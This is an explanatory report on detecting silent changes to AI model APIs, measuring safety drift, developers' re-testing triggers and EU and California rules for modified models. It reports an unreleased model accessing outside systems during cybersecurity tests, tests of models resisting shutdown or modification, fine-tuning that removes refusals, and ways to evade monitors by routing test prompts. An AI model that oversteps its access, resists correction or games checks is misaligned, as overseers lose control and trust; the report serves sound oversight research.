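The study used a single rater, so nobody knows how often a second person would have given different scores. Meta's API was open only to some users for part of the study, which limited what the researchers could check. The paper also gives two figures for how many companies document behaviour changes between versions, four in the text and three in the score beside it. These weaknesses don't affect the main finding much, because a single convincing counterexample would have overturned each zero, and the researchers looked for one.

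### Detecting unannounced changes

The simplest way to check whether a model has changed is to ask it the same questions again. One study found that the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran directly fell from 52% in March 2023 to 10% in June. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the study compared explicitly different versions, although Chishti and colleagues cite it as an example of a model changing without a new version.

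Repeating a question also produces false alarms, because models vary from one answer to the next. In a small test by Chishti and colleagues, a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed one check the next day. They suggest that Anthropic had changed its infrastructure, but they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so a single new failure is weak evidence of a change.

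A more careful tester collects many answers to each prompt in two periods and checks whether the two sets differ more than chance would explain. One method, Model Equality Testing, compares 50-token answers to 25 prompts (a token is a word or part of a word) by counting the positions at which pairs of answers differ. No one has to mark the answers right or wrong. The drawback is that checking one model every hour costs about $146 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

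Token probabilities are much cheaper to monitor. Before a model produces a token, it gives every possible token a probability, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues use them as follows:

1. Send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and save the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens.
2. Repeat this to build up one batch of responses, and collect a second batch later.
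3. Average each token's log probability within each batch. The test statistic is S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|, where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two averages for token i and n is the number of tokens.
4. Shuffle the responses into two random groups many times and recalculate S. If very few shuffles give a value as large as the original, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Averaging is necessary because the probabilities fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model. Providers process many requests together on different machines, which introduces small numerical differences.

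In a test on 290 altered versions of five small open models, the new method gave an altered model a higher change score than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The rate was 67% for Model Equality Testing and 87.8% for repeating 100 algebra questions. The difference between the algebra test and the new method is small enough that it could be chance, but the algebra test would cost $332 a year and the new method 14 cents.

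The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints, each a model served by a particular provider, and found 37 suspected changes over more than four months. Thirty-four involved open-weight models, whose users might have expected more stability. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed a change. When the researchers asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not share details.

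Most providers do not return log probabilities. Only 23% of the accessible endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes from the output alone.

One way to detect changes to a model is to use prompts for which two tokens are tied as its first choice. The tester sets the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so the model always picks its top token. Most prompts then produce the same token every time, and a small change to the model usually doesn't alter it. At a tie, tiny numerical differences make the answer vary between requests. Even a slight change to the weights can break the tie, after which the model gives the same answer every time.

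Ties between the model's top tokens make small changes easier to detect at low temperatures. The squared signal-to-noise ratio for detecting a small change contains 1/τ², where τ is the temperature, multiplied by a term that depends on how much the model's choice of token varies. As τ falls towards zero, 1/τ² grows without limit. The signal keeps growing if there is a tie, because the variation remains, but it disappears if there is one clear favourite, because the variation shrinks faster than 1/τ² grows.

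The tester sends many short prompts three times each and keeps those whose answers vary. The researchers sampled five such prompts 50 times each as a reference, then three times each at every later check. Even if the model hasn't changed, a prompt with two equally likely answers will give the same answer all three times in a quarter of checks. The researchers therefore averaged across prompts and counted a change in live services only if it lasted at least four days.

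Over 23 days, the researchers found eight lasting changes among 53 endpoints. Together AI's public change log confirmed that, in one case, the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. The method does not work on every endpoint, since a broader search found suitable prompts for only 78% of 131 endpoints.

A provider could evade either method by recognising the monitoring prompts and sending them to the old model, but this would risk inconsistencies elsewhere. A provider can also make monitoring more expensive without meaning to. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

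These alarms do not show what changed, because new hardware, a new system prompt or new weights can each trigger them. One of the 37 suspected changes was probably a superficial change in how the provider converted tokens to text. A tester still needs safety tests to find out whether a detected change matters.

### Measuring a change in safety behaviour

In October 2026, Kaplan designed a safety test with a stated limit on how small a change it can detect. It has 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model declines access or resources that its task does not require. Another 30 test whether the model accepts being stopped or modified. Each question appears in six wordings. A third set contains 35 harmful requests. A separate AI model classifies all the answers.

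Kaplan first compared each model with itself by having it answer every question twice. On the self-interest questions, the two results typically differed by about three percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of 40 comparisons, as expected by chance. Most of the noise came from the tested models rather than the classifier, so adding questions would improve precision more than improving the classifier would.

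Kaplan then created changes of known strength by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 6,000 medical answers and varying the share that were subtly harmful. The comparison model had the same training with only correct answers, which separates the effect of the harmful advice from the effect of fine-tuning itself. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of acceptable answers to the self-interest questions.

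| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

The model trained on 75% harmful answers looked unchanged with reasoning on, but the same weights did 30 points worse with reasoning off. In a separate experiment with the same proportion of harmful answers, 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drop from 21 points to 5. A safety result that omits the reasoning setting could be badly misleading. OpenAI lets API users switch off GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so outsiders could make the same comparison on a commercial model.

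The test can also miss small changes, so a result of "no change" doesn't mean there was none. The smallest change it would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 times the standard error. This was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, but between 6.5 and 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for a second model, Llama 3.1 8B. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. For the 75% model with reasoning on, Kaplan could say that any change in self-interest was probably within 3 points either way, which is much more informative than reporting no significant difference.

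Kaplan tested only two small models and made the changes deliberately, so the study does not show how often providers' updates cause this kind of problem. Results for an unmodified model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so a difference that small may not come from a change to the model. To use the test on a commercial update, an outsider needs results from before the update, and so has to start testing before there is any sign of trouble.

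### Did GPT-4o change between May and June 2026?

Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, reports, on weak evidence, a silent update to a dated snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-08-06. If that were right, even recording the snapshot would not be enough to identify a model.

Liu had one model answer questions in one of 11 styles, such as working step by step, and used GPT-4o to compare each answer with a baseline answer. Styles that won became more likely in later rounds. Liu then measured how much earlier training on text tasks affected the preferences that emerged on visual tasks, with zero meaning no effect. The effect averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May and was zero in all eight runs in June. Liu wrote that a silent update was "the only plausible explanation".

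A technical failure seems more likely. The program picked styles at random and adjusted their weights after each verdict, so two rounds of training should almost never have ended with identical weights. If GPT-4o's verdicts were not reaching the program in a usable form, that would explain the zeros in every run. In another part of the study, a GPT-4o run produced zero for both the concentration of preferences and accuracy, and Liu excluded it as a data artefact.

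Both batches also went through api2d, a proxy between Liu and OpenAI. When Liu repeated the experiment on 27 June through a different service, DMXAPI, the effect returned at 0.986. Ten more runs, using two versions of the procedure, gave strong effects and no zeros. The silent-update explanation would require OpenAI to have changed a fixed snapshot and then changed it back. Another possibility is that the two services were supplying different models under the same name.

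Liu treats the later runs as confirmation that the effect is real, but still blames the June zeros on a new version. Liu also lists an official API replication as completed in one place but says in another that nobody attempted one. The statistical test (p < 0.0001) shows only that the May and June results differed, not whether a new model or a broken connection caused the difference.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues had monitored this snapshot from June to December 2025 and detected no change, but it could have been updated in 2026. Running a similar monitor during Liu's experiment and saving GPT-4o's raw replies would probably have settled the matter.

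### Terms that restrict outside testing

A provider's terms of service can discourage people from making these checks. Abraham and Bucknall found such restrictions at six of the nine companies. Cohere's terms explicitly bar using its service for "benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against competing products, and the researchers think these clauses could extend to benchmarking. Together AI, one of the hosts, also prohibits benchmarking.

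The scorecard counts both kinds of clause as a failure to permit testing. This is somewhat harsh, because a ban on benchmarking clearly covers a safety audit but a ban on building a competing product may not. Outside researchers regularly publish tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, including several of the studies described earlier. But companies enforce the broader clauses. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under one of them, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

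Abraham and Bucknall propose triggers for disclosure and new tests, and recommend a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, notify the provider and have no commercial purpose. The last condition could exclude paid auditors and businesses checking a model before using it in their own products.

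## Deciding whether a change calls for new tests

Running every test after every change is too slow and expensive, so developers set triggers for re-testing. A trigger can be a new snapshot, a set increase in training compute, the passage of time, a measured gain in capability, a shift in behaviour or a change to any part of the deployed system.

Four large developers publish rules for deciding when a changed model needs new tests: Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. All four concentrate on severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. An update that made a model ruder or more flattering would not normally trigger new tests under these rules.

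| Developer | When a later version needs a new assessment | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Google | It has material new capabilities that could undermine the case for accepting its risks | The last version that had a full assessment |
| OpenAI | It could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks existing safeguards do not address | Existing reports on capabilities and safeguards |
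| Anthropic | At release if it is significantly more capable, otherwise in the next periodic report | All models whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed |
| Meta | It used substantially more compute, crossed a risk threshold, or gained tools or input types that make it materially more dangerous | For compute, the last version with a published report |

### Every new snapshot

The simplest rule is to test every snapshot before release. This avoids having to guess which updates matter, which is hard to do. Sheng and Lu found no warning sign that consistently predicted which answers an update would spoil. An auditor can also check the rule easily by looking for test results for each snapshot.

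Whether this is practical depends on the test. OpenAI distinguishes "scalable evaluations", which are automated, from "deep dives", such as red-teaming by experts or studies in a biology laboratory. Before releasing any model that its framework covers, OpenAI runs the automated tests. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, can then ask for a deep dive. OpenAI says it relies on automated tests partly because it is releasing models faster, and it plans periodic deep dives to check that those tests are still accurate.

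Frequent testing can also make the tests worse. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a comprehensive assessment every three months. Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months in 2024 because the shorter one had led teams to run tests often instead of making them thorough. OpenAI describes itself as "continually iterating" on its models, so a rule requiring the full set of tests for every snapshot would probably make this problem worse.

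A reasonable compromise is to run quick tests on every snapshot and more demanding ones only when there is a further reason to. Google does roughly this. When a post-training run ends, it does what it calls a material capability change assessment to decide whether the new version needs a full assessment. It looks at the version's origin, size, input types and scores on general benchmarks, and may also run shortened versions of its dangerous-capability tests.

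### Elapsed time

A rule that requires new tests on a set schedule applies even if the model hasn't changed. This is useful because an unchanged model can become more dangerous as people find better prompts or build better tools around it. For this reason, OpenAI treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound. It says it reassesses its tests when methods for drawing out those abilities improve, but it sets no date for doing so.

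A calendar rule doesn't account for how much has changed. OpenAI released or announced four Sol models between July and the end of September 2026. A developer that tested only every six months could have missed them all.

### Effective compute and safety margins

A compute trigger is meant to measure the amount of change directly. Effective compute is the computation used in training, multiplied by a factor for how efficiently the training methods turn computation into ability. In an example from Anthropic's current policy, a developer that uses three times as much computation, with methods that are three times as efficient, increases effective compute ninefold.

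Suppose a developer repeats its full tests whenever effective compute has grown fourfold. It tests a model, finds it safe and carries on training. If a dangerous ability appears after a threefold increase, the developer will pass that point before the next test is due. So the tested model has to be far enough below the danger level that a model with almost four times the effective compute would be below it too.

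This margin can be converted into a test score. Imagine a biology test on which 60% marks the danger level, and suppose that past models gained five percentage points with each doubling of effective compute. The level at which the developer needs to act is

A = T − g × log₂(k) − e

where T is the danger level, g is the gain per doubling, k is the growth allowed between tests, and e is an allowance for measurement error and for better prompting after release. A fourfold increase is two doublings, or ten points. With an allowance of seven points, the developer has to act at 60 − 10 − 7 = 43%. A model that scores 54% looks safe against the danger level of 60%, but its successor could reach 64% before anyone tests it.

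Anthropic used to specify a sixfold buffer between current models and the danger level. With tests at every fourfold increase, the buffer shrinks to a factor of 1.5 (six divided by four) just before the next test, which is a fairly small margin for all the errors in the estimate.

A calendar rule is safe if effective compute grows by less than the buffer between tests. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, it grows threefold in six months, well inside a sixfold buffer. If progress were twice as fast, it would grow ninefold in six months, and a developer with the same buffer and interval would overshoot. Any fixed interval therefore depends on an assumption about the speed of progress, which someone has to keep checking.

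The main advantage of a compute trigger is that developers can schedule tests in advance, because they know roughly how much computation a training run will use before it starts. But the formula relies on scores rising smoothly with compute, and they often don't. A forecast based on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on AISI's hardest network would not have predicted GPT-6 Astra's success. Compute is also becoming a worse guide to ability. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning could produce new capabilities with less training than before, and distillation can give a small model much of a large one's ability with a fraction of the computation.

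Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in 2024, explaining that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine precisely how large the buffer should be. It asked for informal estimates of future progress instead.

Google still uses a margin but publishes no number for it in its framework. It sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk without safeguards. The alert thresholds are meant to flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the alert thresholds. It may also update an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and that the model's risks are acceptable. This makes sense when a test turns out to be too easy, but it also lets a company under commercial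 pressure relax its own threshold, so outsiders would need to see the old threshold, the new one and the reason for the change.

### Gains in capability

For severe risks, the most direct trigger for new tests is a measured gain in what the model can do, whether from more computation, better post-training or a new tool. But measuring that gain already requires testing the model, so the companies use indicators that are easy to measure to decide when to run more demanding tests.

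Google conducts a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, except for low-risk releases such as a trial with a few trusted testers. A later version needs one only if it has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and Google believes that the increase could "materially undermine the justification" for accepting the model's risks. A model far below every danger level can therefore improve a great deal without needing another full assessment.

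The decision to run new tests depends heavily on what counts as a later version of the same model. Google treats two versions as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A version with extensive new post-training would usually still count as the same model, even though post-training can now add a lot of ability. Google therefore relies heavily on its quick check after each post-training run to catch such cases.

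Google sensibly compares a new version with the last one that had a full assessment, rather than just with the previous version. Suppose a gain of ten points triggers a full assessment and each update adds three. A developer that compares each version only with the previous one would never run another full assessment. If it instead compares each version with the last fully assessed one, it would run a full assessment at the fourth update, when the gain reaches twelve points.

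OpenAI's rule covers new or updated deployments with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks an existing safeguards report does not address. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release
- any agent, including a significant one used only inside the company, that substantially extends what AI can do
- a significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as releasing the weights or allowing fine-tuning, that leaves the earlier reports out of date
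- a small update or a distilled model that turns out to be much more capable than expected

Most ordinary updates fall under the last example, which is also the vaguest. OpenAI does not define how large an increase has to be, and a developer could argue that a large gain does not count because it was expected. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

A footnote in OpenAI's April 2025 framework says that distilled, fine-tuned and quantised models ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. This exemption applies only if the original model was below the High threshold. When OpenAI wrote the framework, it had not found any of its models capable enough to pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol are now High in both areas, so the exemption no longer applies there to small models distilled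 from either of them.

The framework has become outdated in other ways. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version. An unreleased model had accessed outside systems during internal cybersecurity tests, and the company had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards successful answers. OpenAI still linked to the 2025 framework when it designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical on 1 September.

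That incident is a strong argument against waiting until release, because a model can do damage while the developer is still testing it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This would make training the trigger, but the document offers early guidelines, and OpenAI was still working on a formal framework.

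Meta has a more systematic way of deciding what is unexpected. For each frontier model, it writes down the expected capabilities, planned uses, input types and computing needs, and looks for similar models, its own or other companies', to form a "reference class". Meta tests these models, compares the new model with them during development and uses the results to trigger further tests. For example, if the new model is much better at programming than its reference class, Meta has a reason to look harder at the risk of cyberattacks.

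The reference class helps only if Meta chooses it well. A comparison with very capable models would make almost any result look normal. A model can also match its class closely and still be dangerous. Meta says it will publish the reference models' results alongside the new model's, which gives readers some chance to judge whether Meta chose well.

Meta promises a "preparedness report" with each frontier release, including updates that involve "a substantial increase in computing resources" or cross a risk threshold. It measures the increase against all the computation used for the last version that had a report. Like Google's comparison, this prevents a series of small updates from escaping notice, but Meta doesn't say how much is substantial. If a model is likely to be more capable in dangerous areas than earlier ones, Meta also requires a preliminary assessment before trying it on a limited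 share of users. Without this requirement, a company could expose millions of people to an untested version by treating the release as an experiment.

### Anthropic's periodic risk reports

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required a comprehensive assessment of a model after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Version 3.0 of the policy replaced this rule with regular reports on all of the company's models together, and version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, keeps that arrangement.

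Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers every model publicly available on its coverage date, which is no more than 30 days before publication. For each model, Anthropic has to describe the safeguards and give the results of capability tests and alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception or sabotage. It can analyse similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping.

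A model released between risk reports gets a system card at release. It needs a separate risk analysis then only if Anthropic judges it "significantly more capable" than all the models whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. That analysis can appear in the system card. Other new models wait for the next risk report. For example, if Anthropic releases a model the day after a report's coverage date, publishes that report 30 days later and publishes the next one six months after that, the model waits about seven months. If Anthropic withdraws the model before the next coverage date, no risk report has to cover it.

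Anthropic has a separate rule for models it uses internally. It must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those it has already analysed. In its next risk report, it must also review how it decided to use such models internally and whether that decision still looks reasonable. The February version of the policy compared internal models with Anthropic's public ones, according to GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.4 compares them with models in earlier reports.

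Under the new system, a public model that stays available will eventually appear in a report, however small the update. This is an advantage over the old compute rule, under which a model could stay below the fourfold trigger, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. But the new threshold, "significantly more capable", is much less precise than "four times the effective compute", and Anthropic alone decides when a model meets it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental principle and argues that the change from version 2.2 broke promises people had relied on.

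The old numerical threshold constrained Anthropic less than it appears to, since outsiders couldn't measure effective compute either. Still, employees and auditors with access to the training records could have checked whether a model had crossed it. They would find it harder to show that Anthropic had wrongly judged a model to be only somewhat more capable. Anthropic also revised the policy four times between February and July 2026, so anyone checking a release needs the version in force on the release date.

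### Shifts in behaviour

GPT-5.5 broke rules more often than GPT-5.1 in Li and colleagues' workplace scenarios. A capability trigger could miss this kind of change, because a model can break more rules without becoming more capable. This is the best reason to have a separate trigger for behaviour.

The companies' severe-risk policies only partly cover behaviour. Google sets a level for a model's stealth and awareness of its surroundings at which Google can no longer rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control. Once a model reaches that level, Google periodically assesses the risk and may consider the model's tendencies. Meta plans to publish a description of how each frontier model should behave, test the model against it and include the results in its preparedness reports. Neither company specifies how much a behaviour score must worsen before it runs a full set of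 new tests.

Choosing that number is difficult because behaviour scores are noisy, as Kaplan's repeated tests of unchanged models showed. A developer that tracks 20 kinds of behaviour, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, should expect an average of one false alarm per update even if none of the behaviours has changed. It can check an alarm by repeating the test before starting a larger investigation. It also has to decide which shifts are bad, since many updates are meant to change how the model behaves.

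### Changes to the deployed system

A component trigger applies when the developer changes anything around the model, such as its system prompt, filters, tools or router. The developer already knows about the change, so it does not need a test to detect it. Only this kind of trigger would reliably catch a weaker filter before users do. A weaker filter leaves the model's abilities and tendencies the same, but the safeguards no longer match those in the safety report.

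OpenAI and Meta both have limited versions of this trigger. OpenAI's covers "significant new features" if they make the earlier reports inapplicable. Meta requires a report when additions such as code execution, tools for biological analysis, or new inputs or outputs (for example, images, speech or robot control) materially increase capabilities in the dangerous areas. Meta also updates an existing report if the model is involved in a major incident or if the company gives people more access to it, for example by releasing the weights of a previously closed model.

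Developers edit prompts and adjust filters so often that running full tests after each edit would be wasteful. Component triggers also work only for changes the developer knows about. Nobody would have logged Anthropic's accidental routing errors or the unauthorised edits to Grok's system prompt beforehand. Developers have to monitor the system's behaviour to catch such changes.

### The three-part trigger proposal

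Abraham and Bucknall propose combining three triggers, each with a different consequence.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough change in benchmark scores, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous ability | Run a full new evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move beyond a calibrated limit | Update the documentation |
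| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, retrieval, routing, tools, computation per answer or tokenizer (the part that splits text into tokens) | Log and disclose the change within a fixed time |

The proposed system would replace phrases such as "material change", which appear in laws and codes of practice but rarely have clear limits. Its best feature is that the amount of work required depends on the evidence. Editing a system prompt requires only a log entry. If the edit changes the model's answers, the drift trigger requires new documentation, and if it makes the model refuse far fewer dangerous requests, the capability trigger requires a full evaluation. The drift trigger would also catch accidental and unauthorised changes that were never logged.

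Abraham and Bucknall describe their numerical thresholds as illustrative, and leave open how to calibrate them and which behaviours should count. A regulator or company would still have to complete the design. Their proposal also suits hosted models better than open-weight ones, which other people can download and modify without telling the original developer.

The weakness they discuss most directly is optimisation against the test. If a developer has to run a full evaluation only when scores on a fixed set of prompts change, it has a reason to keep those scores steady, while the model's behaviour elsewhere can drift. This could happen without intent to cheat, since engineers fix the failures their tests reveal. Even without such tuning, old tests can miss new weaknesses, as Mitra's reused attacks did with Gemma 3.

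Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use private ones, and accept that neither would solve the problem completely. If the tests change, a developer can't tell whether a different score comes from the new model or the new questions. The developer could keep a fixed set of questions for comparing versions and add a private set that changes with each release. It would then run the old model on the new private questions as well, which is possible only if it has kept the old snapshot.

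## Legal duties when a model is modified

When a developer updates a model, the law may require it to reassess the model's risks, revise a report to a regulator or publish a new one. The EU and California both have such rules, but their definitions differ. The EU treats everything a developer builds on one large pre-training run as a single model, and the developer must keep assessing that model's risks. California requires a new report for each "substantially modified version" of a model and lets large developers decide what that means.

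| Rules | What counts as a modification | Who has to act | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, updates by the original developer | Later development continues the same model | The developer | Continuously |
| EU AI Act, changes by another company | Training with more than a third of the original compute normally creates a new provider | The company making the change | Within two weeks, if the original model poses systemic risk |
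| EU Code of Practice | A change that materially undermines the case for accepting the model's risks | Companies that signed the Code | Before release, if the change is deliberate |
| California's SB 53 | A "substantially modified version", which the law does not define | Frontier developers | Before or at deployment |

### What counts as the same model in the EU

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Its heaviest duties concern models "with systemic risk", whose abilities rival those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks.

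Distillation, quantisation and the merging of weights make it hard to tell whether the result is a new model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a model as starting with its large pre-training run and including whatever the provider later develops from that run, before or after release, so two products with different names can legally be the same model.

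Under this definition, an ordinary update does not require a new notification, but the provider must still keep its technical documentation current and assess systemic risks throughout the model's life. The Commission suggests combining continuous checks with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions, but does not say how long the intervals should be.

An update can also bring a model under the systemic-risk rules for the first time, because compute from successive stages of training is added together. If a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations and later uses another 3 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning, the total passes 10²⁵ and the developer has to notify the Commission.

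Distillation is harder to classify. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, spends 10²⁴ having it write private training text, and then uses 3 × 10²⁴ to train a small model on that text. If the small model is a new model, its total is 4 × 10²⁴, because the European Commission excludes the compute used to train the large model. If it is a further development of the large model, it is part of a model that already has systemic risk. The guidelines don't clearly settle which applies when the small model has its own weights, though the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

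The broad definition also affects deadlines. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and this deadline covers those models throughout their lifecycle. A developer could heavily post-train one of these older models in 2026, sell the result as a new version and argue that the 2027 deadline still applies.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also test models itself and request their recall.

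### When another company modifies the model

A business that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's main test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵. If the business can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

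A business that crosses the one-third threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on the duties for such models, including notification. Its technical documentation has to cover only the modification. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the threshold as a firm condition, but the guidelines call it "indicative", so a smaller modification that greatly increased the risk might still trigger these duties.

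Compute is a poor guide to whether a modification makes a model less safe. Training on the ten examples that undid a model's refusals in Xie, Song and Luo's experiment would use a tiny fraction of the threshold compute. Abraham and Bucknall add that the compute test does not cover many changes outside the weights, such as a new filter or router.

The threshold keeps thousands of small businesses from taking on the legal duties of a company that built a frontier model. It also leaves some responsibility with the original provider. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how modifications above it will change the risk, which implies that the provider should try to anticipate the effects of smaller ones.

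The threshold never applies to the original developer, as the law firm Orrick notes in *EU Commission* (2025). In the Commission's view, a company could double the compute used on its own model and still have the same model. Fine-tuning through an API is less clear, because the customer chooses the data while the developer keeps control of the weights. The Commission decides case by case who made the modification and treats control of the weights as an important factor.

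The AI Act's definition of "substantial modification" applies to AI systems, mainly high-risk ones such as recruitment software. It covers changes that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. It doesn't determine when a general-purpose model needs new tests.

### Updating a model report

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains more detailed rules for updates. Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues drafted its safety chapter. The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta declined. Companies that don't follow it must show another way that they meet the same duties, and can expect more questions from the Commission about their modifications.

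Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a signatory sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report describes the versions on the market and how their risks and safeguards differ. It must also explain why the risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. The company therefore sets some of its own triggers for re-testing in advance.

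After release, the company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". Possible grounds include further post-training, new tools or more computation per answer, if they materially change what the model can do or tends to do. A serious incident or a better testing method can also be enough, even if the model hasn't changed.

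A company that updates the report must do a full risk assessment, but it can reuse parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate. If the company changed the model deliberately, it must finish the assessment and the report before releasing the change. In other cases, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish them. Signatories also run lighter tests between full assessments, at trigger points that they choose and justify in their safety frameworks.

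A company must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip this if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". The first exception doesn't include the word "materially", so on a literal reading, a small update that did not require an immediate report could still prevent a company from skipping the next regular one.

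The AI Office receives an updated report within five business days of the company's final approval. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can take up to 15 more business days, provided it sends an interim report. The AI Office may therefore see the full report only after the public has started using the new version.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The Code requires less work for a model that is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have completed the full assessment, with a report submitted to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The company must also know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

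The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk materially.

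The company applies these conditions to each systemic risk separately. A new model could be similarly safe on biological weapons risk but not on cyberattack risk. The company would then still need outside evaluators for the cyberattack risk.

For a risk that meets all three conditions, the company doesn't have to arrange independent external tests. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly report. The Code also removes the duty to publish a summary of the report. But the company still has to identify the model's risks, run the benchmarks and justify the comparison to the AI Office.

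If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. This matters because a new attack on the reference model could undermine the safety case for every model that relies on it.

The conditions are stricter about capabilities than about behaviour. The company has to measure capabilities with benchmarks, but the third condition covers only differences the company knows about. A model that has become easier to talk into harmful answers could meet the conditions if nobody has run the test that would reveal the change.

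The Code also doesn't clearly prevent a company from using each version of a model as the reference for the next, so small gains could add up to a large one without a full assessment. The Code could be read to rule this out, because a model that skipped parts of the full assessment has not completed it and so can't serve as a reference. Comparing every version with the last one that had a full assessment, as Google's policy does, would avoid the problem.

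### What California requires

California's frontier AI law, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. That total includes operations used for the original training and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. As in the EU, a series of updates can bring a model above the threshold.

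A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The basic report covers details such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report if it contains this information. According to the National Law Review, these duties are already in effect.

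SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", so the state applies each large developer's own definition. Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code requires these developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide when their models are "substantially modified enough" to need a new report. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports, but not frameworks, so they have no official definition.

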